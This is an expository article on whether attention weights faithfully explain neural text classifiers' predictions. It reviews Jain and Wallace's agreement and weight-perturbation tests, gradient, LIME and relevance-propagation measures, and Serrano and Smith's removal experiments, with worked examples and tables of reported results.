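# How models that explain themselves with attention weights are built and tested

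## What attention weights are and what it means for them to explain a prediction

Attention is a component of neural networks that assigns a number to each element of an input, such as a word in a sentence, a region of an image or a visit in a patient's health record. These numbers, called attention weights, are non-negative and usually sum to one. The network multiplies a vector for each element by that element's weight, adds up the results and makes its prediction from the sum. Developers can shade each element according to its weight to produce an attention map, which many of them show to users as the reason for the prediction. For example, a classifier that labels a film review negative might display the review with the word "waste" shaded dark red.

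Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that the shading does not show what produced the label in a common type of text classifier. Researchers have disputed the question since.

### From translation to explanation

Attention came into wide use through machine translation. In earlier translation networks, an encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Translation quality dropped sharply on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept one vector for every source word. Its decoder computed a new weighted sum of those vectors before producing each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose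 from 17.82 to 26.75.

They also plotted the weights as a grid that anyone who reads both languages can check, with English words along one side and French words along the other. Most of the strong weights lay on the diagonal, since the two languages mostly share a word order. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the strong weights followed the reversed word order. For the "l'" in "l'homme", the weights fell on both "the" and "man". This makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it.

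It was easy to start treating attention weights as explanations, since they link the input to the rest of the network and training tunes them for the task (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022, *Is Attention Explanation?*). Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* that attention is an important means of explaining how neural models work, provided that the task aligns inputs with outputs, as translation and summarization do. Jain and Wallace later quoted the sentence, without that condition, as a common view in the field. They listed six works from 2015 to 2018 that claimed attention provides interpretability, and added that one of the two of them had made the claim himself.

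A classifier produces a single label, so there is no output word to align with an input word. The grid shrinks to one row of weights, which a reader cannot check against a dictionary. Researchers still use attention to interpret classifiers, however. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) describes a classifier for video game reviews and credits the classifier's attention-weighted sum with better interpretability.

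### How a model computes the weights

A text classifier with attention works in four steps. An encoder turns each word t into a vector hₜ. In the classifiers of the 2010s this was usually a recurrent network, which processes the words one after another, often in both directions. A scoring function then gives each vector a number eₜ. The softmax function turns these numbers into weights:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

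The weights are now all positive and sum to one. The model then computes the weighted sum c = Σₜ αₜhₜ, and an output layer with learned parameters θ uses it to make a prediction, ŷ = σ(θ·c). For a yes-or-no label, σ converts the score θ·c into a probability.

Two scoring functions are common. Both compare hₜ with a query Q, a vector that stands for what the model needs at that point: the state of the decoder in translation, or the question in question answering. Additive scoring, from Bahdanau and colleagues, passes the two vectors through a small network with learned parameters v, W₁ and W₂:

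eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q)

Scaled dot-product scoring multiplies the vectors directly and divides by the square root of their length m:

eₜ = hₜ·Q / √m

This form comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that without it the softmax ends up in regions where its gradient is almost zero, which slows learning. If the components of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m. With m = 64, the size used in the original transformer, the raw scores have a standard deviation of 8. Two words whose raw scores differ by 8 would receive weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. After the division, the scores differ by 1 and the ratio is 2.7 to 1. The choice of function seems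 to matter little for the question of explanation, since Jain and Wallace ran their tests with both functions and got comparable results.

A classifier with no question to answer can drop the query and score each word from hₜ alone, as the game review model does. In a transformer, every word has its own query, and each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The encoder of the original transformer had eight heads in each of six layers, so a single sentence yields 48 tables of weights. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit. It is easier to see what a weight can and cannot show in the classifier, which has only one row of weights.

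### Weight and contribution

Suppose such a classifier receives the three-word headline "Film wastes talent" and must label it positive or negative. A word's output score, θ·hₜ, is the score the output layer would give to that word's vector alone. Before the final σ, the output layer only multiplies and adds, so the total score is exactly the sum of each word's contribution, αₜ(θ·hₜ). Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, write the classifier as a sum of weighted vectors that feeds a linear layer.

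| Word | Attention weight | Output score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| wastes | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| talent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The contributions sum to −0.49, which corresponds to a 38% probability of a positive label, so the classifier predicts "negative". An attention map would shade "Film" twice as dark as "wastes", even though "Film" raises the score slightly and "wastes" lowers it by ten times as much. The shading is misleading because each contribution is the attention weight multiplied by a second factor, which the map leaves out. Weights are also never negative, so the map cannot show that "talent" counted against the predicted label.

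Even the last column needs to be read with care. Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that each of their encoder's vectors contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby, so the vector at "Film" may contain some information about "wastes". Weights and contributions belong to vectors, and anyone who maps them onto words is assuming that each vector still mainly represents its own word.

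### Faithfulness and plausibility

People who call a map a good explanation may mean that it is accurate or that it is convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish the two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The map of "Film wastes talent" is unfaithful, but it is also implausible, so a user might notice that something is odd. Suppose instead that "wastes" had a weight of 0.8 and an output score of −0.1, and "Film" had a weight of 0.1 and an output score of −6. The shading would fall on "wastes", the word any reader would pick, but most of the negative score would come from "Film", perhaps because bad reviews in the training data often began with that word. This map would be plausible but unfaithful,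 and nothing in it would make a user suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also warn against testing explanations by whether they help users. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. For the same reason, they argue, human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility.

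Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, while built-in explanations are part of the model's own computation. Some researchers prefer built-in explanations on the ground that they are faithful by design, and attention weights look like a strong candidate because the model multiplies by them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, and they cite attention as a case where later work put that claim in doubt.

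They also thought faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where the two disagree. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs.

Measuring that degree remains hard because no one can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Researchers instead rely on proxies with different assumptions, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. These proxies can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) deals with pairs of measures that rank the same two explanations in opposite order. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts a checkable definition with two conditions.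 The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input. The model's training must also have covered that kind of intervention, so a test that masks words, for instance, must use a model trained on masked text.

### Four other ways to score importance

Many tests compare attention weights with some other importance measure. Four of these recur in the literature.

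Gradient importance measures how fast the output changes when an input element changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it with a linear model, where the size of each coefficient shows how much its pixel matters. Near a given image, a deep network is approximately linear, and the coefficients of the approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes them all. Some researchers use the derivative alone and others multiply it by the input, and the choice can reverse a ranking. In the headline example, with the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of the score with respect to hₜ is αₜθ. Its size differs between words only because of the weight αₜ, so "Film" ranks first. Multiplying the derivative by hₜ gives the contribution, and "wastes" then ranks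 first.

Integrated gradients repairs a blind spot of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as though x had played no part. Their method picks a baseline input x′ that stands for absence, such as a black image or an all-zero word vector, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

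IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores of all elements add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. The original paper also argued that the method was uniquely justified. Others found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave new sets of conditions that only this method satisfies. The user still has to choose the baseline.

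Leave-one-out deletes an element, runs the model again and records the change. Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, so a negative score means the model does better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82. Jain and Wallace recorded only the absolute size of the change in the output. In attention models, deleting an element also changes the remaining weights, because they must still sum to one. If "Film" is deleted from the headline and the other vectors and their raw scores stay the same, the weight of "wastes" grows from 0.3 to 0.75. The total score moves from −0.49 to about −1.38, a change of 0.89. Deleting "wastes" flips the label, unlike deleting "Film", but changes the score by only 0.65.

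Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to each unit i that feeds it the share

Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ

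where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the strength of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Positive relevance at the input is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. The rule needs adjusting where the denominator is zero, and the constraints that define the method allow more than one solution.

If the attention weights stay fixed and the calculation stops at the encoder's vectors, this rule and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both return exactly the contributions in the table. The measures give different results once the calculation passes through the encoder or lets the weights respond to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison across six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The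 survey concludes that no such method is free of assumptions. A low correlation between attention and one of these measures is therefore weak evidence against attention until we know how well the measures agree with each other.

### Kinds of test

Researchers check attention weights in five main ways:

- An agreement test correlates the weights with another importance measure.
- A weight-change test alters the weights, leaves the input alone and records the change in output.
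- A removal test deletes or masks input elements in order of their weights and records the change in output.
- A test with planted ground truth uses data in which the researcher has fixed beforehand which elements determine the answer, and checks whether the weights pick them out.
- A comparison with people sets the map beside human annotations, or measures whether it helps users, and so concerns plausibility and usefulness.

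Removal tests are common for images. *CAMAL* (2026), a method that trains image models with segmentation masks, tracks the model's confidence as it deletes the most attended pixels and as it puts them back. *CVTA* (2026), a model for irregular time series, changes the weights instead, setting those of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. On the PhysioNet clinical data, this raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while doing the same to the three least attended variables had almost no effect. The paper takes this as evidence that the weights are faithful.

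In the headline example, setting the weight of "Film" to zero and rescaling the other weights has the same effect as deleting the word. The score moves by 0.89, more than for either of the other words, even though "Film" contributes just 0.06. Most of that movement comes from the weight that passes to "wastes". This suggests that a large change shows only that the output depends on how the weight is distributed. Removing an element's weight can cause such a change even when the element carries hardly any evidence.

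## Text classifiers: do attention weights agree with other importance measures?

If attention weights show which words drove a prediction, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other importance measures. Jain and Wallace expected this of any faithful attention map, and they also expected that changing its weights would change the prediction. Later agreement tests mostly follow Jain and Wallace's design.

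### The models and the data

Their main model is the four-step classifier from the previous section. Its encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word can depend on the words on both sides.

For contrast, they also trained a model with what they call an "average" encoder, which processes each word separately. It passes each word's vector through a linear layer and sets negative values to zero, so the attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors that each depend on only one word.

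Seven of the datasets are for classification: two sets of film reviews, tweets about drug reactions, newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball, news articles, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries. Four are for question answering. The last, SNLI, is for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average length ranges from 8 words in the simplest question-answering task to 2,188 in the summaries of patients with anemia. The recurrent model did well on most of the classification data, with an F1 score of 0.88 on the IMDB film reviews and 0.94 on the newsgroup posts.

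### The test step by step

For each text in the test set, the procedure is:

1. Run the model and record the attention weights and the output.
2. Compute each word's gradient importance, with the attention weights held fixed, and drop its sign.
3. Delete each word in turn, run the model again and record how far the output moves. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For a yes-or-no label, this is just the change in the probability of "yes".
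4. Correlate the ranking by attention weight with the ranking from step 2, and then with the ranking from step 3.

In step 2, each word enters the model as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. The derivative with respect to that 1 equals the dot product of the word's vector and the gradient with respect to that vector. Step 2 therefore uses the version of gradient importance that multiplies the gradient by the input.

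A small change to a word changes both the vector that the model averages and the attention weights it averages with. Jain and Wallace exclude the second effect by treating the weights as a separate input. They argue that an attention map displays one particular set of weights, so the measure should show how the output responds to a word when the model pays it the amount of attention shown. Leave-one-out cannot hold the weights fixed in this way, but it gave similar results, which suggests that fixing the weights did not produce the main finding.

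### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item first, and discordant if they do not. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and around 0 for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs on which two rankings agree is (1 + τ)/2.

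The headline "Film wastes talent" has three pairs of words. If the encoder does not mix information between words, gradient importance is proportional to the size of each word's contribution, and leave-one-out importance can be calculated from the same numbers.

| Word | Attention weight | Size of contribution | Change in probability when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| wastes | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
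| talent | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Attention and gradient importance disagree about the order of "Film" and "wastes" but agree on the other two pairs, so τ is only (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Leave-one-out ranks the words in the same order as attention, so τ = 1 even though the attention map is misleading.

### What the test found

The table gives the mean τ between attention weights and each measure. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest means across classes or, for bAbI, across its three tasks.

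| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradients | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Average encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
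| Anemia summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

On IMDB, the recurrent model's attention weights and gradients ranked about two-thirds of word pairs in the same order of importance, compared with the half expected by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, they did so for only 54 to 57% of pairs, although this classifier was one of the most accurate.

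Nearly every IMDB review gave a statistically significant correlation, but a correlation can be significant without being strong. The average review has 179 words, which form about 16,000 pairs, enough to distinguish even a weak correlation from zero. SST sentences average only 19 words, and fewer than 60% of them reached significance, even though their mean τ was slightly higher.

Jain and Wallace found that leave-one-out and gradients agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either, except on SNLI. The average gap was more than 0.2 when they compared gradients and attention against leave-one-out, and about 0.25 when they compared leave-one-out and attention against gradients.

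They also raised an objection to their own metric. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their order is close to arbitrary, but τ counts pairs of these words as much as any other pairs. They replied that this noise should also lower the correlation between leave-one-out and gradients, and the correlations for the average encoder, but both stayed high. They did not rule out that attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words.

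### Why the encoder matters

With the average encoder, much of the agreement follows from arithmetic. Each vector depends on one word, so with the weights held fixed and any bias terms left aside, gradient importance is the attention weight times the size of the word's output score, up to a factor that all words share. Leave-one-out also contains the weight. If sₜ is the output score of word t and S is the total score, deleting the word changes the total by

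αₜ / (1 − αₜ) × |sₜ − S|

For "Film" this is 1.5 × 0.59, or about 0.89, the figure from the previous section. Both measures rise with the attention weight, so they will tend to correlate with it unless the output scores vary a lot. A τ of 0.65 is therefore weak evidence in favor of the map. This tendency also makes the average encoder a less convincing control for noise than it first appears.

In the recurrent model, a word affects the output through every vector that carries some trace of it. Its gradient importance adds up all these effects, each multiplied by the attention weight of the vector it passes through:

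gₜ ∝ |Σₛ αₛ θ·(∂hₛ/∂xₜ)|

where xₜ is the input entry that marks word t as present. The word's own weight αₜ controls only one term in this sum. If the encoder copies the evidence of "wastes" into the vector at "Film", a high weight on "Film" lets that evidence through. Gradients then credit "wastes", while the map credits "Film".

Jain and Wallace hypothesized that this mixing caused the trouble. If they are right, the weights may describe fairly well how the model uses its vectors, and the error comes from displaying them over words. The output scores could also vary more in the recurrent model, which would lower τ without any mixing. Their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

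They expected better agreement where a few words nearly determine the label, and gave the tweets and the diabetes summaries as examples. The results by class only partly support this. The correlation with leave-one-out was higher for the positive class than for the negative class on the tweets (0.40 against 0.29), but lower on the diabetes summaries (0.38 against 0.44).

### The same relation in a transformer layer

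Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what gradients and attention have in common in a classifier with one transformer-style attention layer and no recurrent encoder. The model makes two vectors from each word's embedding eₜ. A key, Wₖeₜ, determines the attention weight through its dot product with a query q. A value, vₜ = Wᵥeₜ, is the vector that the weight multiplies. With one head, and with θ for the parameters of the output layer, the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding is

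αₜ Wᵥᵀθ + (αₜ/√m) (θ·vₜ − Σₛ αₛ θ·vₛ) Wₖᵀq

where m is the length of the key vectors. The part before the plus sign is the effect through the value vector, with the weights fixed. The rest is the effect through the weights, which Jain and Wallace had cut out. It depends on whether the word's output score lies above or below the weighted average, since moving attention towards a word with an above-average score raises the total.

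Both parts are proportional to αₜ, so we can expect some correlation with attention. As in the headline example, the size of the gradient with the attention weights fixed ranks the words exactly as attention does. Multiplying that gradient by the word's embedding gives the word's contribution, here αₜ(θ·vₜ), which can rank the words differently. A researcher could therefore report perfect or poor agreement for the same model, depending on which measure they used.

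Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that removes many random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. The coefficient of each word in the linear model is its importance. For one head and a long text in which no word repeats, the coefficient is approximately

1.5 × (αₜ θ·vₜ − α′ₜ θ·v′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. LIME therefore measures a word's contribution relative to the placeholder's. If the output layer cancels a word's value vector, so that θ·vₜ is zero, a large attention weight on it no longer matters.

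For one review in the paper, every method marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that it counted against a positive label. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" first.

The paper concludes that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights because they take the output layer into account. The argument is strong for this model, since the formulas show exactly what attention leaves out. The argument is harder to extend to a full transformer, where approximation errors can build up over many layers and non-linear steps.

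### Do the other measures agree with each other?

A low τ is evidence against attention only if the measure it is compared with is reliable. Jain and Wallace said they did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and that how high the correlation "should" be is subjective. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) replaced attention with established measures in the comparison.

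They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. SHAP estimates a word's average effect across different combinations of the other words, and the two versions build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They tested Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier and DistilBERT, a small transformer. DistilBERT has many heads and layers, each with its own attention weights, so they used a method called attention rollout to combine the weights into one score per word. They trained three copies of each model and explained 500 predictions per copy on each dataset.

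The table shows the range of mean τ on three of the five datasets. The last column leaves out the two pairs in which one method builds directly on the other.

| Model and dataset | Attention against the five measures | The five measures against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDB | 0.20–0.25 | 0.56–0.74 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.11–0.14 | 0.44–0.87 |
| Recurrent, SNLI | 0.22–0.32 | 0.16–0.27 |
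| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.13–0.25 | 0.07–0.14 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.05–0.14 | 0.04–0.29 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.14–0.22 | 0.06–0.15 |

On DistilBERT the objection holds, because a low τ would disqualify the other measures as well as attention. Hardly any two measures agree, and on IMDB and SNLI attention agrees with the others at least as well as most of them agree among themselves. Even the two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.11 on IMDB.

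For the recurrent model on film reviews, however, the established measures largely agree with each other, and attention disagrees with them. General disagreement among measures therefore cannot explain Jain and Wallace's result on this kind of data.

Neely and colleagues also object to using rank correlation to measure agreement. For one film review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" and the heatmaps looked much alike, but the average τ between methods was only 0.01. This was because the methods ordered the unimportant words differently, and τ counts those differences as much as differences among the important words. Comparing only the top few words would avoid this, but there is no principled way to choose how many. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. When two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important.

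Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop evaluating attention by rank correlation and instead try several methods and have people check which explanations fit their intuition. The advice to stop is well supported for transformers. The proposed replacement is weaker because people can only use intuition to judge whether an explanation is plausible, as Jacovi and Goldberg had argued two years earlier, though Neely and colleagues suggest combining this check with other diagnostic tests.

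### What an agreement test can still show

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only when both compute the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering the input. Jain and Wallace's two measures don't meet this condition, because one holds the attention weights fixed and the other lets them change. In the headline example, that difference alone changes which word ranks first.

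*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) extends the point to models that write text, arguing that no single standard works for judging every importance measure because the measures answer different questions. For instance, scores for words the model has already written do not explain how the prompt shaped the answer.

Some disagreement also comes from biases in the measures themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six importance measures on two BERT-type classifiers and argues that measures can favor particular words or positions, depending on the method, the model and the random seed used in training.

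An agreement test can still show whether one measure can stand in for another. Reading off attention weights takes almost no computation, so they would be a convenient substitute for integrated gradients or LIME. On the recurrent film review classifiers, that substitution would give a substantially different ranking, whichever measure is more faithful. The result is most informative when the researcher also reports how well the other measures agree on the same model and data, as the table above does. To decide which ranking is right, the researcher has to intervene on the model or data in a way that has a known answer.

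### Agreement in current models

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares the 20 words scored highest by each of five methods, including one that combines attention with gradients, for a transformer that sorts medical abstracts into disease categories. It measures the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists that share nine of their 20 words score 9/31, or 0.29. Agreement was higher in well-defined disease categories and lower where the model was unsure, so a single average can hide a good deal of variation.

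There is less evidence on raw attention weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that they correlate weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values, which measure how words jointly affect the output, but this is based only on a preliminary look at selected sentences.

Correlations are higher for language models when researchers average over a whole document. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) averaged the attention that each token (a word or piece of a word) receives over all heads and output positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They compared this average with the token's gradient influence on all the model's next-token predictions. After they removed the general effect of position, the mean Spearman correlation, another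 measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.534 across 85 documents. It rose to 0.635 when they multiplied each weight by the size of the vector that the head passes on, which is part of the factor missing from an attention map. Spearman correlations are usually higher than τ. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, 0.534 would correspond to a τ of about 0.37, the same as for Jain and Wallace's recurrent model on IMDB.

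This averaged attention depends mostly on the text. Across 67 language models, each model's scores correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document. Maiorca and colleagues found that gradient influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, two models with no attention mechanism, matched the attention scores of the other models about as well as a transformer's did. Averaged attention can thus indicate which parts of a text matter to language models in general, but explaining why one classifier labeled one review negative requires something more specific.

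## Text classifiers: what happens when the weights are changed?

After their correlation experiment, Jain and Wallace ran two tests in which they changed the attention weights in the same trained classifiers. They reasoned that if a very different attention map leaves the prediction unchanged, that map is as plausible an explanation of the prediction as the original.

### Shuffling the weights

The simpler test reassigns the existing weights to the words in random order. The encoder's vectors and the output layer stay as they were. For each text, Jain and Wallace did this 100 times and measured each change in the output as they had for leave-one-out, by the total variation distance:

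TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

The sum runs over the classes. The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 when the two outputs put all their probability on different classes. They kept the median of the 100 changes and plotted it against the highest weight in the text.

In many texts with one very high attention weight, the median change in the prediction after shuffling the weights was close to zero. If the heavily weighted word decided the label, most shuffles should have changed the prediction by moving its weight to another word. In one film review, the attention map shaded "waste" and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, but the median change was 0.006.

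That figure understates the change in the score because probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move when the score changes. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.016 takes an increase of about 0.48 in the score, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.62. Small changes in probability are therefore weaker evidence against attention when the model is very confident.

Discharge summaries that mention diabetes were an exception, since shuffling the attention weights changed the model's predictions for them a lot. Jain and Wallace again attribute this to the few words that nearly determine the label.

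### Searching for the most different weights

Their other test searches for weights that are as far as possible from the original ones but change the output by no more than a limit ε. They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m)

Here m is the average of the two sets, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ). The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both.

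The search looks for several sets of weights at once. It rewards sets that are far from the original weights and from each other, and it penalizes changes in output beyond ε. The result for a text is the largest divergence among the sets that keep the change in output within ε.

Many texts had values close to 0.69. For the film review above, the search moved the weight from "waste" to other words, mainly "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Very different alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the maximum weight was high. Positive diabetes cases were again the exception.

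Jain and Wallace cautioned that the search may find other explanations that are also valid, and that the model's own attention component might rarely produce the weights the search finds.

### The headline under other weights

Different attention weights can give the same output, as the headline "Film wastes talent" shows. The table compares the original weights with equal weights and with a set chosen to look very different from the original.

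| Word | Output score | Original weight | Contribution | Equal weight | Contribution | Different weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| wastes | −2.0 | 0.3 | −0.60 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −0.80 |
| talent | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Total | | | −0.49 | | −0.47 | | −0.50 |

With equal weights, the probability of a positive label rises only from about 0.380 to 0.385. With the last set of weights, it is 0.378, even though those weights diverge from the original by 0.31 and their map would leave "Film" blank and shade "talent" darkest. Both changes in probability are within Jain and Wallace's limit of 0.01.

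The three maps have little in common, but "wastes" supplies all of the negative score in each. Any weights that keep the output within the limit must give "wastes" between 0.26 and 0.41, and the other two words can share the remainder in any proportion. Shuffling can move the weight on "wastes" outside that range, and the median change in probability over the six possible orders of the original weights is 0.12. The alternative maps therefore conflict only if we read the weights as importance, because the contributions show that the same word decided the label in each map.

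More generally, new weights can never change the total score by more than the gap between the highest and lowest output scores in the text. If the encoder spreads the evidence so evenly that every vector has a similar output score, shuffling the weights will barely change the total. Later work reported by Bibal and colleagues is consistent with this. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that all input words in such models have roughly the same influence on the prediction, and gave this as one reason why attention is not a faithful explanation. An attention map with one dark word is misleading in such a model because putting the weight on almost any other word would have given much the same prediction.

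### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) made a more limited change by setting chosen weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one. They then checked whether the predicted class changed, which they call a decision flip. The encoder's vectors stayed the same, so the test shows only whether the weights correctly rank those vectors by importance. They consider this the lowest standard attention could be expected to meet.

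Serrano and Smith used questions sorted by topic and three sets of reviews sorted by rating, with five or ten classes each. Some of their models first weight the words within each sentence and then weight the sentences. For the version with a recurrent encoder, they removed the highest-weighted sentence and, separately, another sentence chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of texts with each outcome.

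| Dataset | Average sentences per text | Only the highest flips the decision | Only the random one does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The highest weight clearly matters more than a random one, but removing it left the decision unchanged in at least 85% of texts, even for Amazon reviews, which have only about four sentences each. This may be partly because several sentences point to the same class, so the model can do without any one of them.

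Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time, from the highest down, until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the order given by attention weights with a random order and two orders based on gradients. The first uses the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. With a linear output layer, this gradient reflects how strongly an element's vector favors the predicted class, which an attention map does not show. The second multiplies that gradient by the attention weight.

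In the headline example, removal in order of attention takes out "Film" and then "wastes" before the label flips. Both gradient orders remove "wastes" first, and the label flips immediately.

The real models behaved similarly. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than a random order.

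The weights still carry useful information. In 14 of Serrano and Smith's 24 models, removing only the element ranked highest by gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing only the one ranked highest by attention weight. Removing the element with the highest product of gradient and weight flipped more decisions than using weight alone in all 24. This fits the headline calculation, where a word's contribution depends on both its weight and its output score.

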